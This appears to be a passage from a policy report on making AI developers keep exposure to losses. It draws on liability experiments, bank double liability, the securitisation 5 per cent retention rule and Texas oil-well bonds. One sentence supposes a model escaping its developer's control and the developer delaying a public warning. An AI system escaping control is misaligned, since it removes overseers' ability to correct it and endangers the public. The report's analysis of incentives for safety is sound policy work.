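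A language model also could not easily stand in for a group of human participants. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven patterns of play, the human games covered all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

### Paying for harm to strangers

Kornhauser and Schotter (1990), in *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents*, asked people how much they would spend to make an accident less likely, knowing that they might have to pay for the harm. In theory, strict liability and negligence should have led to the same spending. In a survey of such experiments, McAdams (1998) reports that people under strict liability spent too much at first and too little later, while those under negligence stayed closer to the best level. If companies behaved the same way, a developer might take less care over time even though its exposure stayed the same.

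The experiment did not test what happens when people cannot pay, and no real person suffered the harm. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) addressed both points with 180 students at the University of Jena in Germany. Each student made decisions as a possible injurer and had 40 tokens, earned by doing sums. In each of five rounds, they could spend 1 token to cut the chance of an accident from 5 to 1 per cent. An accident wiped out another student's savings of either 30 tokens, which the injurer could repay in full, or 50, which the injurer could not. The students then played five more rounds with new partners.

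The share of opportunities in which students paid for the precaution depended on the liability rule, but hardly at all on whether they could pay for the harm:

| Rule | Injurer can pay in full | Injurer cannot pay in full |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Strict liability | 68 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Negligence | 69 per cent | 72 per cent |

This does not show that limited assets are harmless. The precaution cut the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points, so under strict liability it was worth paying 1 token for if an injurer had at least 25 tokens to lose. The students always had at least 35, like the developer in the earlier example that has $100 billion at stake in a $200 billion disaster and still gains from taking the precaution. Testing whether injurers stop taking care below the threshold would have required giving some of them only 10 or 20 tokens.

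Another experiment did find that limited means reduce care. In *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021) studied two firms that jointly cause environmental harm and can invest beforehand to make it less severe. The later version, *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, reports that firms invested too little when they might be unable to pay their share. The two experiments are compatible because, in theory, a firm needs more at stake to invest in making an accident less severe than in making one less likely.

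### Care without a financial reason

Angelova and colleagues' most surprising result is that students took the precaution half the time even when they had no liability. A purely selfish student would never have done so. Students who described themselves as more selfish took it less often, and liability seems to have worked mainly by changing these students' behaviour. If the same is true of AI developers, a retention rule would change behaviour most at companies whose managers care least about outsiders.

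Liability may also influence people who have little money to lose. In *Law and Norms*, participants chose between actions that benefited themselves but could harm others. A liability rule made them give more weight to those harms, even when the expected penalty was too small to deter them. A legal duty might similarly affect managers at a developer that could pay for only a fraction of a disaster.

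In the second set of rounds in Angelova and colleagues' experiment, students without liability took more care when the victim had 50 tokens to lose instead of 30, but students with liability did not. Having to pay compensation may have made the liable students think less about the victim, but the evidence is weak because this was one comparison among several.

### From the laboratory to a company

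Laboratory experiments can isolate one cause at a time. McAdams notes that if a theory fails even in these simple conditions, there are strong grounds to reject it. The liability experiments support the basic claim that people take more care when they must pay for harm. They also count against the assumption that everyone takes a precaution as soon as it is financially worthwhile, since participants passed up about a third of such opportunities under strict liability.

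Small stakes may explain some of this. Skipping the precaution under strict liability cost a student at most about 10 euro cents a round on average, so students had little reason to think carefully about it. A company with billions of dollars at risk could hire analysts to study the decision, so it might respond more consistently than the students.

Other simplifications probably make liability look more effective than it would be for a developer. Students knew the exact chance of an accident, how much the precaution would reduce it and when they would have to pay. An AI developer would have to guess the chance of an accident and the effect of a precaution, and could spend years in court disputing when it has to pay.

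Results can also depend on who takes part. McAdams describes an experiment by Block and Gerety in which harsher penalties deterred students more than prisoners, while prisoners responded more to the likelihood of punishment. A retention rule makes the penalty harsher without making a court more likely to find the developer liable. Experiments on students could therefore be a poor guide to the rule's effect if managers respond to penalties more as the prisoners did.

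Finally, the participants in the race and in the Jena experiment risked their own earnings. At a large developer, managers decide how much care to take, but most of the loss falls on shareholders. A manager with a fixed salary and few shares might respond less to retained exposure than a student participant with 40 tokens.

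## Natural experiments: bank owners who could lose more than their shares

For about seventy years, the owners of most American banks could lose more than they had invested. If their bank failed, their shares became worthless and they could also be billed for up to the amount they had invested. This rule, called double liability, did not apply to every bank, so economists can compare banks whose owners had more to lose with banks whose owners had less. They call this a natural experiment because laws or accidents of history, rather than researchers, put similar firms under different rules.

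### How double liability worked

A bank share had a par value, normally the amount shareholders had originally paid the bank for it. The owner of a share with a par value of $100 could lose the share and then owe up to $100 more. Several states used this rule in the early nineteenth century, and in 1864 Congress applied it to national banks, which hold a federal charter. Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) report in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* that by 1930 the rule covered every national bank and the state-chartered banks of 34 states. In the other states, shareholders of state banks generally had single liability, meaning the ordinary limited liability of a company's owners.

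A simple example shows how double liability could change a bank's lending. Suppose a bank has $10 million from its owners and $90 million from depositors, and ignore interest on the deposits. Safe loans would bring in $104 million, leaving the owners with $14 million. Riskier loans have a 60 per cent chance of bringing in $118 million and a 40 per cent chance of bringing in $70 million. They bring in less on average, but owners with single liability would be left with an average of $16.8 million, because depositors bear part of any loss. Under double liability, the owners must also pay $10 million if the loans go bad. This reduces their average to $12.8 million, so they prefer the safe loans.

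### Collecting from shareholders

When a national bank failed, a receiver working under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal bank regulator, sold its assets and billed its shareholders. *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts, 2021) describes how shareholders tried to avoid paying. Some delayed, so the courts let receivers charge interest. Some transferred their shares to friends who had no money. Others held their shares through another company, but the receiver could bill that company's own shareholders. A similar rule for AI developers would stop a parent company from limiting its losses by putting its models in a subsidiary with few assets.

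Even so, receivers collected only $95 million of the $181 million they demanded, or 52 per cent. They collected less than 18 per cent in a tenth of the failures and more than 85 per cent in another tenth. Depositors and other unsecured creditors recovered 63 cents of each dollar they were owed, including about 10 cents from shareholders.

Shareholders can therefore be judgment-proof too. If the owners in the example expected to pay only 52 per cent of the bill, the riskier loans would be worth $14.7 million to them, again more than the safe ones. The collection rate may understate the deterrent, though, because a shareholder who could pay only half might have lost everything he owned.

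Owners could avoid the bill by closing a weak bank while it could still repay its depositors, much as an AI developer might abandon a dangerous project before anyone was hurt. Of the 14,394 national banks chartered by 1937, 5,907 had closed voluntarily. Tufts and Tufts note that researchers have taken this as a sign that double liability prevented many failures. But owners also close banks for other reasons, so the number alone is not a measure of the rule's effect.

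### Why the rule ended

During the Great Depression, many shareholders received bills under double liability when they were already short of money. Often they had played no part in running the bank, and their resentment grew into a political campaign against the rule. In 1933, Congress created federal deposit insurance, which also seemed to make the rule unnecessary, and let national banks issue new shares without double liability. A 1935 law let them end it for existing shares from July 1937.

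The legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller argued in 1992 that abandoning double liability was a political decision and an economic mistake. If they are right, a similar rule for AI investors might be hard to keep in force after a disaster. Investors would have to pay just as AI shares were falling, and many of them would have had no say in the developer's decisions.

### Early comparisons between banks

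*The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (Esty, 1998) examined 84 publicly traded banks in California, Illinois and Missouri from 1900 to 1915. California's bank shareholders had unlimited liability, while Missouri's had only single liability. Banks under stricter liability rules held a smaller proportion of risky assets, and the value of their assets and shares fluctuated less. They were also less likely to increase their holdings of risky assets after losing money, when owners with limited liability have little left to lose from a gamble. Because the sample covers only three states, some other difference between them could explain the results.

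*Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I* covers 1878 to 1912 and also finds that banks whose shareholders would have owed more if the bank failed appear to have taken less risk.

Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, found that double liability reduced risk-taking in the United States but did not guarantee stability when trouble was widespread. In state-level data from 1892 to 1930, states with single liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer during banking crises, particularly in 1930.

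One possible reason is that banks with double liability could operate with less of their owners' money. *Double Liability at Early American Banks* (2015) finds that banks borrowed more relative to their capital after a rule change increased their shareholders' liability. A bank with half as much capital becomes insolvent after a loss half as large, even if its shareholders will later owe the difference. An AI developer could likewise keep less money in the company because its investors were liable for its debts.

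### Bankers who married before and after a law

The experiments on students left open whether managers would be careful with other people's money. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran 2021) comes closer to an answer by comparing bank managers in New England between 1867 and 1880. In that period, new laws protected a married woman's property from her husband's creditors. A banker who married after his state passed such a law therefore stood to lose less of his household's wealth if his bank failed than one who had married before.

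Banks whose managers married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital and were slower to admit losses. They made more risky and fraudulent loans, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest among bankers whose liability fell most. Bankers who married later were probably younger on average, which might have made them more reckless, but age would not easily explain why the effects grew with the amount of wealth protected.

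This is the closest match to a founder or chief executive deciding how much risk an AI company should take. It suggests that exposure works when the people making the decisions bear it. A retention rule would expose founders who held much of their wealth in the developer's shares.

### Four thousand banks in the Great Depression

The most detailed comparison is *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021), which covers about 4,200 state-chartered banks from the end of 1928 to February 1933. It pairs single-liability areas with neighbouring double-liability areas, such as parts of Missouri and Kentucky, and compares only banks of similar size. Both areas in each pair were in the same Federal Reserve district, so they had the same regional central bank. They also had similar failure rates among national banks, which had double liability everywhere.

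About 29 per cent of the banks with double liability got into trouble, compared with 37 per cent of those with single liability. Most of the difference came from takeovers:

| Outcome | Difference under single liability | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Closed permanently | 3.1 points higher | 20 per cent more |
| Taken over by another bank | 5.9 points higher | 69 per cent more |
| Raised new capital after losses | 0.7 points higher | 33 per cent more |
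| Closed temporarily | 0.9 points lower | 27 per cent fewer |
| Any of these | 8.4 points higher | 29 per cent more |

Bank takeovers during the Depression usually meant that a bank was in trouble. In 84 per cent of the takeovers for which figures exist, the combined bank wrote off some of the capital that shareholders had paid in.

If liability made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 8.4 points only about 3 per cent of the time. Aldunate and colleagues also used national banks to adjust for any remaining differences in local economic conditions. The gap then grew to 10 points but became less certain, since chance alone would produce one that large about 10 per cent of the time. Adjusting for all the other differences in state regulation that they measured reduced the 8.4-point gap to 6.3 points.

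Riskier bankers might also have chosen state charters to avoid double liability. Aldunate and colleagues checked this by looking only at banks with too little capital to qualify for a national charter, and the effect was at least as large.

#### Risks that outsiders could not see

In 1928, before the Depression began, the two groups of banks had similar amounts of debt and cash, so the single-liability banks must have differed in some way that their accounts did not show. Aldunate and colleagues think they had made riskier loans, or gambled more after their first losses. Official records support this explanation. They list borrowers' failure to repay as the main cause of the extra closures, and depositors rushing to withdraw as a lesser one.

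If greater exposure made bankers more careful about loans that outsiders could not judge, it might also improve safety decisions that an AI regulator cannot observe. For example, a regulator can count a developer's safety staff but may struggle to tell whether managers take their warnings seriously.

The design also avoids a problem with comparing rich and poor firms, which is that rich firms may fail less often because they have more money to cover losses. Double liability brought in money only after a bank had failed, so that money could not have kept the bank open. The lower failure rate must have come from how owners, managers or depositors behaved beforehand.

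Aldunate and colleagues cite less favourable studies of the same years. County-level research found no significant link between shareholder liability and bank closures, and a study of about 40 New York City banks found that those with limited liability had less volatile assets. The Aldunate study has a larger sample and a more careful comparison, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat 29 per cent as a precise estimate.

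### Depositors with less reason to watch

Anderson and colleagues argue that double liability had a drawback, because depositors who expected shareholders to cover some of their losses had less reason to watch the bank. In the earlier example, if the riskier loans failed, depositors would lose $20 million under single liability but only $10 million under double liability. They would be less likely to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, and a banker who did not fear withdrawals might take more risk.

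To test this, they compared banks in New York, where state banks had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, where state banks did not. They looked only at members of the Federal Reserve, which had to meet the same capital and reserve requirements. They measured the difference between state and national banks within each state, then compared the two states' differences to remove the effects of local conditions.

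The study found no sign that double liability led banks to hold more cash or capital between 1925 and 1929. During the Depression, deposits at single-liability banks shrank by 2.75 percentage points more every six months than deposits at double-liability banks. The single-liability banks had also been paying higher interest, probably because their depositors wanted compensation for the greater risk.

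The first finding is consistent with the lower failure rate under double liability, because Aldunate and colleagues also found little difference in cash and capital before the Depression. Anderson and colleagues see the withdrawals as evidence that unprotected depositors were more vigilant, while Aldunate and colleagues think depositors were leaving banks that were in worse condition. Both explanations could be partly true.

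The loss of vigilance should matter less for AI developers. Strangers whom an AI system might injure have no deposits to withdraw and usually no other way to put pressure on the developer beforehand, so promising them compensation removes little existing pressure. The problem could still arise with business customers, who might check a developer's safety less carefully if they expected a reserve to cover their losses.

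### Capital requirements

Regulators now rely on capital requirements, which force owners to put more of their own money into a bank before losses occur. This money absorbs losses and can prevent a failure, whereas double liability raises money only after one. It is also already in the bank, so nobody has to collect it from thousands of shareholders. The 52 per cent collection rate is a strong argument for making an AI developer set its reserve aside in advance.

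Unlike a capital requirement, double liability leaves money with shareholders until the bank fails, so they can use it in other businesses. A capital requirement can also reduce a bank's future profits, which can weaken its incentive to be careful. Double liability avoids some of that loss.

The effect of capital requirements on behaviour is harder to measure. Aldunate and colleagues point out that requirements vary little between banks in the same country, and that extra capital makes a bank less likely to fail even if its managers act as before. They conclude from their results that capital requirements probably also make banks more cautious. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because a bank can meet a capital requirement without its owners having more to lose.

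If a bank with $8 million of capital and $100 million of loans must raise its capital from 8 to 10 per cent of its loans, its owners could add $2 million, which would give them more to lose. The bank could instead cut its lending to $80 million, which would leave their stake at $8 million. If it sold the loans to a firm outside the rules, the risk would move to that firm instead of disappearing. The rule that lenders keep 5 per cent of the loans they bundle and sell is meant to give sellers a continuing stake.

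An AI developer could similarly shrink a reserve based on token revenue by keeping a dangerous model for internal use or licensing it to a company the rule did not cover, though the model might be just as dangerous.

### From bank shareholders to AI investors

A bank's failure was easy to establish. Once its assets could not cover its debts, a receiver could bill the shareholders without proving that they or the managers had done anything wrong. Failures were also common enough for owners to take the threat seriously. More than a third of American commercial banks disappeared during the Depression. An AI developer might doubt that a disaster would ever happen, or expect to win the court case afterwards. Either belief would make the same exposure less effective than it was for banks.

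Bank owners also differed from some investors in AI developers. Federal law required each national bank director to own at least $1,000 of the bank's shares at par value, and managers often held large stakes. Many owners therefore knew the bank well and could change how it operated. An investment fund with a small stake in an AI developer might have neither that knowledge nor that influence. Some scholars think double liability had already become less effective in the 1920s because share ownership had spread to more people.

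Romano, Enriques and Macey (2020) are more optimistic about large institutional investors. In *Extended Shareholder Liability for Systematically Important Financial Institutions*, they propose that shareholders of the largest financial firms owe a fixed extra amount if the government rescues or winds up the firm. The amount would depend on how much damage the firm's failure could do to the rest of the financial system. They would let shareholders insure against these payments so that the investors best able to bear the risk end up holding it, whereas retained exposure would forbid such insurance.

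Extra liability might also drive away wealthy shareholders and leave those who could not pay. Martin Van Buren, a governor of New York who later became US president, warned that it might attract shareholders of "low character". Aldunate and colleagues say that studies of historical banks do not support this concern. The problem could be more serious for AI developers, whose potential losses are much larger relative to what investors have paid in.

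Lawmakers would also need a new way to set the amount of liability. Par value worked for banks because it represented money paid in, but many modern companies give their shares a par value of a fraction of a cent. Basing liability on the price that investors originally paid the company would be closer to the old rule. The developer in the earlier example has $50 billion at stake and would need $80 billion at stake for a precaution to be worthwhile. If its investors had paid the company $50 billion for their shares, double liability would raise the total at stake to $100 billion, assuming they paid in full. At the collection rate for national banks, the total would be only $76 billion, and managers trying to protect their shareholders would still decline the precaution.

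## Natural experiments: lenders made to keep five per cent

A rule adopted after the 2008 financial crisis is the closest precedent for making a company keep a fixed share of its risk. It covers securitisation, in which a sponsor pools many loans and sells investors securities that pay out as the borrowers repay. The sponsor is either the original lender or a company that buys the loans from it. The securities are divided into layers. The bottom layer absorbs the first losses, and the top layer loses money only once the layers below it are gone.

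Before 2008, lenders who expected to sell their mortgages within weeks had little reason to check whether borrowers could repay. Section 941 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore requires sponsors to keep at least 5 per cent of the risk that borrowers will not repay. The European Union has a similar minimum. The American rule also forbids sponsors to hedge the retained risk or pass it on, much as a developer would be barred from insuring its retained exposure.

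### A slice or the bottom layer

A sponsor can comply in two main ways. In vertical retention it keeps 5 per cent of every layer. In horizontal retention it keeps a bottom layer worth 5 per cent of the whole deal. It can also combine the two. On a $1 billion pool of loans, the two forms lead to very different losses:

| Loss on the pool | Loss on a 5 per cent slice of every layer | Loss on a $50 million bottom layer |
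|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent ($10 million) | $0.5 million | $10 million |
| 4 per cent ($40 million) | $2 million | $40 million |
| 10 per cent ($100 million) | $5 million | $50 million |
| 30 per cent ($300 million) | $15 million | $50 million |

If the pool loses 4 per cent, the holder of the bottom layer loses 20 times as much as the holder of the slice. But once losses pass $50 million, the bottom layer is wiped out and its holder gains nothing from preventing further losses. The holder of the slice has a weak incentive to prevent losses, however large they are.

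A fixed reserve for an AI developer would work like the bottom layer. A rule requiring the developer to pay a percentage of all damage would work like the slice, although a large enough disaster would still exhaust the developer's assets.

The amount kept also depends on whether the 5 per cent is measured by market value or face value. The American rule uses market value, and the bottom layer of a commercial mortgage deal sells for only about half its face value because buyers expect losses. According to Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi (2019), in *Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation*, 5 per cent of market value is therefore about 10 per cent of face value. Among deals issued from 2000 to 2016, only those from 2008 had lost more than that share of face value on average by the end of 2017. Compared with these losses, 5 per cent is a strict requirement. Every sponsor whose figures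 they could check kept almost exactly the minimum.

### Safer loans after the rule

On 24 December 2016, the rule took effect for commercial mortgages, which are loans on property such as offices, shops and apartment buildings. Furfine (2018), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, compared 62,155 loans that sponsors securitised before and after that date. About four-fifths of the loans were in deals guaranteed by government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the rule exempts. Furfine used these exempt loans to account for changes that affected the whole market.

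Covered loans became safer but more expensive:

- Borrowers could borrow 3.6 percentage points less of the property's value, or $360,000 less on a $10 million building.
- The property's income exceeded the loan payments by a wider margin, equal to an extra 26 per cent of those payments.
- Interest rates rose by 0.47 percentage points, or $47,000 a year on a $10 million loan.

By June 2018, covered loans were also about 5 percentage points less likely to be in trouble than these terms would predict. This suggests lenders improved their checks in ways outsiders could not see. The evidence is early, though. Only 4.6 per cent of all the loans were in any trouble, and most of those borrowers were on a watchlist but still paying on time.

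Sah and Singh (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Retention Rules on CMBS Loan Underwriting*, also found safer loan terms after the rule but, unlike the other study, found lower interest rates. Neither study shows that lending as a whole became safer, because risky borrowers may have gone to lenders that did not securitise their loans.

The rule applies to sponsors, and some lenders sell their loans to a sponsor and keep nothing. Furfine found that among apartment loans, borrowing relative to property value fell only where the lender was also a sponsor. This fits the evidence from New England's bankers that exposure works best on the people who make the decisions.

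Lenders also hurried to beat the deadline. In the first half of 2016 they typically took 3.5 months to securitise a loan the rule would cover, but in the second half they took just over two. The time they took with exempt loans showed no obvious change. If lenders rushed out their riskiest loans first, Furfine's comparison exaggerates the improvement. An AI rule announced well in advance could likewise encourage developers to release models before it took effect.

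*The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior* (Hibbeln and Osterkamp, 2020) examines what lenders in Europe do after selling a loan. It compares similar home loans that the same lender securitised at the same time, some in deals with retention and some without, and finds strong evidence that retention reduced moral hazard. Because the lender is the same in each comparison, the result cannot come from careful lenders choosing retention more often. The equivalent for an AI developer would be continuing to monitor a model after its release.

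### First-loss investors who sold their stake

Before the rule, specialist investors usually bought the bottom layer of commercial mortgage deals. They inspected the loans and could ask the sponsor to remove bad ones, and other investors relied on them to do so. According to Levitin and Wachter's *The Commercial Real Estate Bubble* (2013), this changed in 2004, when collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) outbid these specialists. CDOs were funds that repackaged risky commercial property debt and sold it on to other investors.

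CDOs also gave the specialists a way to sell their stakes without other investors noticing. Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani (2019), in *Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?*, found that when specialists kept less of the bottom layer, the layers above it were significantly more likely to default. The effect came entirely from stakes the specialists sold to affiliated CDOs within 12 months of the deal.

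The specialists might have sold their stakes in the deals they knew to be bad. To rule this out, Ashcraft and colleagues used differences in the specialists' access to CDO funding, which affected how much they could sell but should not have affected the quality of a particular pool. The result held, which makes this some of the best evidence that exposure itself improves care.

It also shows why outsiders need to be able to see the exposure. An AI developer's founders could borrow against their shares or sell them privately, which would leave them with less to lose even if the company's reserve stayed intact.

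Exposure to losses does not help people who misjudge the risk. As Furfine notes, the economist Paul Willen argued in 2014 that the crisis was worse partly because financial firms had kept too much property risk. If so, a retention rule would have added to the problem.

#### Whether the form of retention is a signal

A sponsor that knows its loans are good expects to lose less by keeping the bottom layer, so choosing to keep it, known as horizontal retention, might reassure investors. Flynn and colleagues tested this on 206 commercial mortgage deals from 2017 and 2018. Investors accepted yields 0.07 to 0.10 percentage points lower on deals with horizontal retention. For the riskiest investment-grade securities, the difference was 0.6 to 1 percentage point.

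But the rule lets sponsors of commercial mortgage deals pass the bottom layer to one or two outside investors, who must hold it for at least five years. Sponsors that choose the horizontal form always do this. Flynn and colleagues argue that the choice is still informative, because the outside investor studies the loans and pays less for a bad pool.

Furfine and Zborowski (2026), in *Selling Risk Retention Bonds Signals Low Quality Collateral*, reach the opposite conclusion. They find that loans in these deals performed worse, and that the difference in yields disappears after reasonable changes to the analysis. Their evidence deserves more weight on safety because it covers how the loans performed, whereas yields reflect what investors expected. A sponsor that sells the bottom layer still complies with the rule but keeps little exposure to losses.

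An outside investor must examine every loan and have enough money to bear the losses, so selling to one is not pure evasion. An expert who stands to lose money takes the sponsor's place, much as Weil would have an insurer watch over a developer. CRE Daily's *CMBS Conduit Leaders Shift Risk-Retention Market* (2026) reports that one firm, Rialto Capital, bought the bottom layer in three of the ten main multi-borrower deals in the first quarter of 2026. Six of the ten combined horizontal and vertical retention.

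### Loan funds that a court set free

For a little over 15 months, the rule also covered managers of open-market collateralised loan obligations, or CLOs. These funds buy loans to companies on the open market and sell investors securities backed by them. Managers had to keep 5 per cent because regulators reasoned that a manager "indirectly" transfers loans by telling a fund which ones to buy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Half Trillion Dollar Ruling*.

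In February 2018 a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that the managers were not "securitizers" under section 941 and need not keep any credit risk, according to Justia's summary of *The Loan Syndications and Trading Assoc. v. SEC* (2018). The regulators did not seek further review, and the ruling took effect that April, according to Sidley (2018), the law firm that represented the managers' trade association.

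The ruling created a natural experiment in removing exposure, but economists do not appear to have compared the quality of the funds' loans before and after it. Morgan Stanley analysts predicted that the end of the rule would add $10 billion to that year's new funds, according to GlobalCapital's *CLO credit quality could weaken without risk retention, says Morgan Stanley*. They thought this might weaken credit quality because suitable loans were scarce. Even if quality did fall, it would therefore be hard to tell how much of the fall was due to managers having less to lose.

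The rule's effect on competition is clearer. BloombergQuint's *Wall Street's Hot CLO Machine Freed From Post-Crisis Rules* (2018) reported that large managers had set up new companies to hold the required stakes, while smaller ones struggled. The case also shows that a rule's reach depends heavily on how it defines who is covered. A law that applied only to companies that "train" a model might not cover a company that bought a finished model and made it more dangerous.

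### Exemptions and borrowed stakes

Reckless home lending was central to the crisis, yet the rule exempts most securities backed by home loans. According to the Richmond Fed, a sponsor does not have to keep any of the risk if every loan in the pool meets a standard of safety. The Philadelphia Fed (2018) says that most residential deals are exempt because their loans already meet the standards of the government-sponsored companies that buy them. Those companies guarantee repayment, so they already bear all the credit risk, and a requirement to keep 5 per cent would add nothing.

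Commercial mortgages have a safety exemption too, but regulators made it so strict that only about 4 per cent of the covered loans in Furfine's sample would have qualified. How strict such an exemption is matters as much as the 5 per cent itself. An AI rule that exempted models certified as safe could cover nearly every frontier developer or almost none, depending on how strict the certification standard was.

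A firm can also borrow to pay for its stake. Banks competing for CLO business offered managers loans against their retained stakes, according to GlobalCapital's *Securitization*. Suppose a manager borrows $40 million against a $50 million stake. The manager has only $10 million of its own money at risk if the lender can claim nothing but the stake, but it can still lose the full $50 million if the lender can also claim its other assets and those assets cover the loan.

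A ban on pledging the reserve would stop an AI developer from borrowing against it, but not from raising the money with an ordinary loan that it could not repay after a disaster.

### Protecting the stake instead of the investors

Even a large, genuine stake may not lead to the behaviour lawmakers want. *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?* (Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues, 2025) examines securities backed by short-term loans on buildings awaiting renovation or new tenants. Sponsors of these deals keep about 18 per cent on average, including the whole bottom layer.

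When many of the loans go bad, built-in tests are supposed to divert cash from the sponsor to the investors who rank above it. Broxterman and colleagues found that sponsors often avoided failing these tests by changing the terms of troubled loans or buying them out of the pool at full price. Sponsors that also controlled the companies managing the loans did this more often and reported fewer defaults.

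When a sponsor buys a bad loan at full price, retention is partly working as it should, because the sponsor spares its investors the loss. But the loss moves to the sponsor's accounts, where those investors may not see it, and the sponsor can absorb losses only while it has money. An AI developer with a large reserve would have a similar reason to hide an accident or deny that its model caused one, so a retention rule would need a separate penalty for concealment.

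Mayer and Gan found another problem in commercial mortgage deals. The companies that handle troubled loans were slower to sell off the properties when they held the bottom layer themselves and the deal was in serious trouble. To see why, suppose selling now would cost the pool $60 million, wiping out a $50 million bottom layer and costing other investors $10 million. Waiting has an even chance of reducing the total loss to $30 million or raising it to $110 million.

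Waiting increases the average loss from $60 million to $70 million. The bottom layer's average loss falls from $50 million to $40 million, while the other investors' rises from $10 million to $30 million, so the holder of the bottom layer prefers to wait.

An AI developer could face the same choice after a model escaped its control. If the damage already exceeded its reserve, the developer would lose nothing more by delaying a public warning and hoping to recover the model quietly. A rule could counter this by letting developers that report promptly keep part of their reserve.

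### Investors and strangers

Retention in securitisation protects people who choose to buy. Investors who distrust a pool can pay less or refuse it, and even before the rule they relied on someone taking the bottom layer. Furfine found that between 2004 and 2007 this layer averaged 3.4 per cent of a deal's face value and was larger for riskier pools. Under the rule it is about 10 per cent for nearly every deal with horizontal retention. This increased the stake, but investors lost a signal they had used because the size of the layer no longer varies with risk.

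Members of the public who might be injured in an AI disaster have no such bargain with the developer. This strengthens the case for a legal requirement, but it makes the securitisation evidence a less reliable guide for AI, because some of the improvement in loans may have come from sponsors trying to satisfy investors.

Five per cent might also be too little for an AI developer. In the earlier example, a developer needs $80 billion at stake before it will spend $0.8 billion to halve the chance of a $200 billion disaster. If it had to pay 5 per cent of the damage, it would have only $10 billion at stake, and the $0.8 billion precaution would reduce its expected losses by only $0.1 billion. Lenders may have responded to a small stake because asking a borrower for a larger deposit costs them little, whereas a developer that delays a release could lose its lead.

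## Natural experiments: oil wells, fuel tanks and toxic waste

Unlike mortgage investors, people living near a leaking oil well or fuel tank are in much the same position as strangers whom an AI system might injure. Many companies that own wells and tanks could not pay for the damage they might cause, and changes in American law have altered how much some of these companies stand to lose.

### Texas makes oil producers post a bond

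When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it so that it does not leak methane or contaminate groundwater. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an "orphan" and the public usually pays to plug it. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond. Producers could get the bond from an insurer for a yearly premium. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based the premium on a company's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs.

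Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of Texas's bond requirement. Texas producers renew their licences every year in a month the state assigns, and each needed a bond by its first renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. During that year, some producers therefore had to hold a bond while similar ones did not yet need one.

The rule drove out small producers but had almost no effect on large ones. These figures cover companies that were already producing before 1997:

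| Size of producer | Left in the year before the rule | Left in its first year | Left in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 per cent | 28.3 per cent | 8.4 per cent |
| Second fifth | 9.9 per cent | 22.1 per cent | 6.6 per cent |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 per cent | 13.5 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 per cent | 9.2 per cent | 4.7 per cent |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 4.3 per cent |

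Even the largest fifth included companies with only about $1 million in annual revenue. Departures fell below their earlier level after the first year, so the bond probably hastened some departures that would have happened anyway.

Most of the small producers' output moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The smallest three-fifths of producers transferred 15.6 per cent of their leases that year, compared with 9 per cent in the surrounding years. Among the smallest four-fifths, output fell by about 5 per cent when a producer became bonded. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests that the social cost of that production may have exceeded its benefit.

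Pollution fell too. Before the rule, producers leaving the business abandoned a total of about 16 wells a month. Afterwards, they abandoned about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24 per cent, though this change is only marginally significant. Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of drilling rigs, or by 51 per cent when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana to account for wider trends.

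The blowout figure is the hardest to interpret. It covers the whole state, so it combines the effect of companies becoming more careful with the effect of careless companies leaving. It also starts in June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before anyone needed a bond. The smallest four-fifths of producers ran only about 40 per cent of the leases, so changes among them alone could not produce such a large fall unless they had caused most of the blowouts.

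The bonds were also small. A company with 100 wells must post $250,000, or $2,500 a well, while plugging one typically costs $20,000 to $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. At $30,000 a well, a failing company with 100 wells would save $2.75 million by abandoning them and forfeiting its bond. Fear of losing the bond therefore cannot explain much of the improvement at companies of this size. More likely, insurers charged risky companies more or turned them away, and these companies then sold their wells to stronger ones. Under a rule that made AI developers hold their own assets, no insurer would screen them in this way.

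### Bonds that fall behind the cost

Abandoned wells remained a problem in Texas after the rule took effect. In 2025 the state had nearly 8,900 orphan wells and more than 150,000 inactive ones, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Regulators must start enforcing a new law on inactive wells in September 2027. Mother Jones (2025) reports that Texas plugged 82 wells in one month for more than $2.7 million, or about $33,000 each. At that price, plugging all the orphan wells would cost about $290 million.

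Bonds on federal land were no better. According to government figures in Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Reform Federal Oil and Gas Bonding*, they averaged $2,122 a well in 2019, and 84 per cent were too small to cover plugging even at $20,000 a well. In 2024 the government raised the minimum amounts, which dated from 1960, to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for all of a company's wells in one state. Plugging a well and restoring the surface costs $71,000 on average, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), so $500,000 pays for seven wells. Regulators can demand more from a company with a history of violations.

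An AI reserve fixed in dollars could become outdated much faster, because a developer's newest model may be far more dangerous than the one lawmakers had in mind. Tying the amount to computing power or revenue would help it rise as models become more dangerous, though neither measures danger well.

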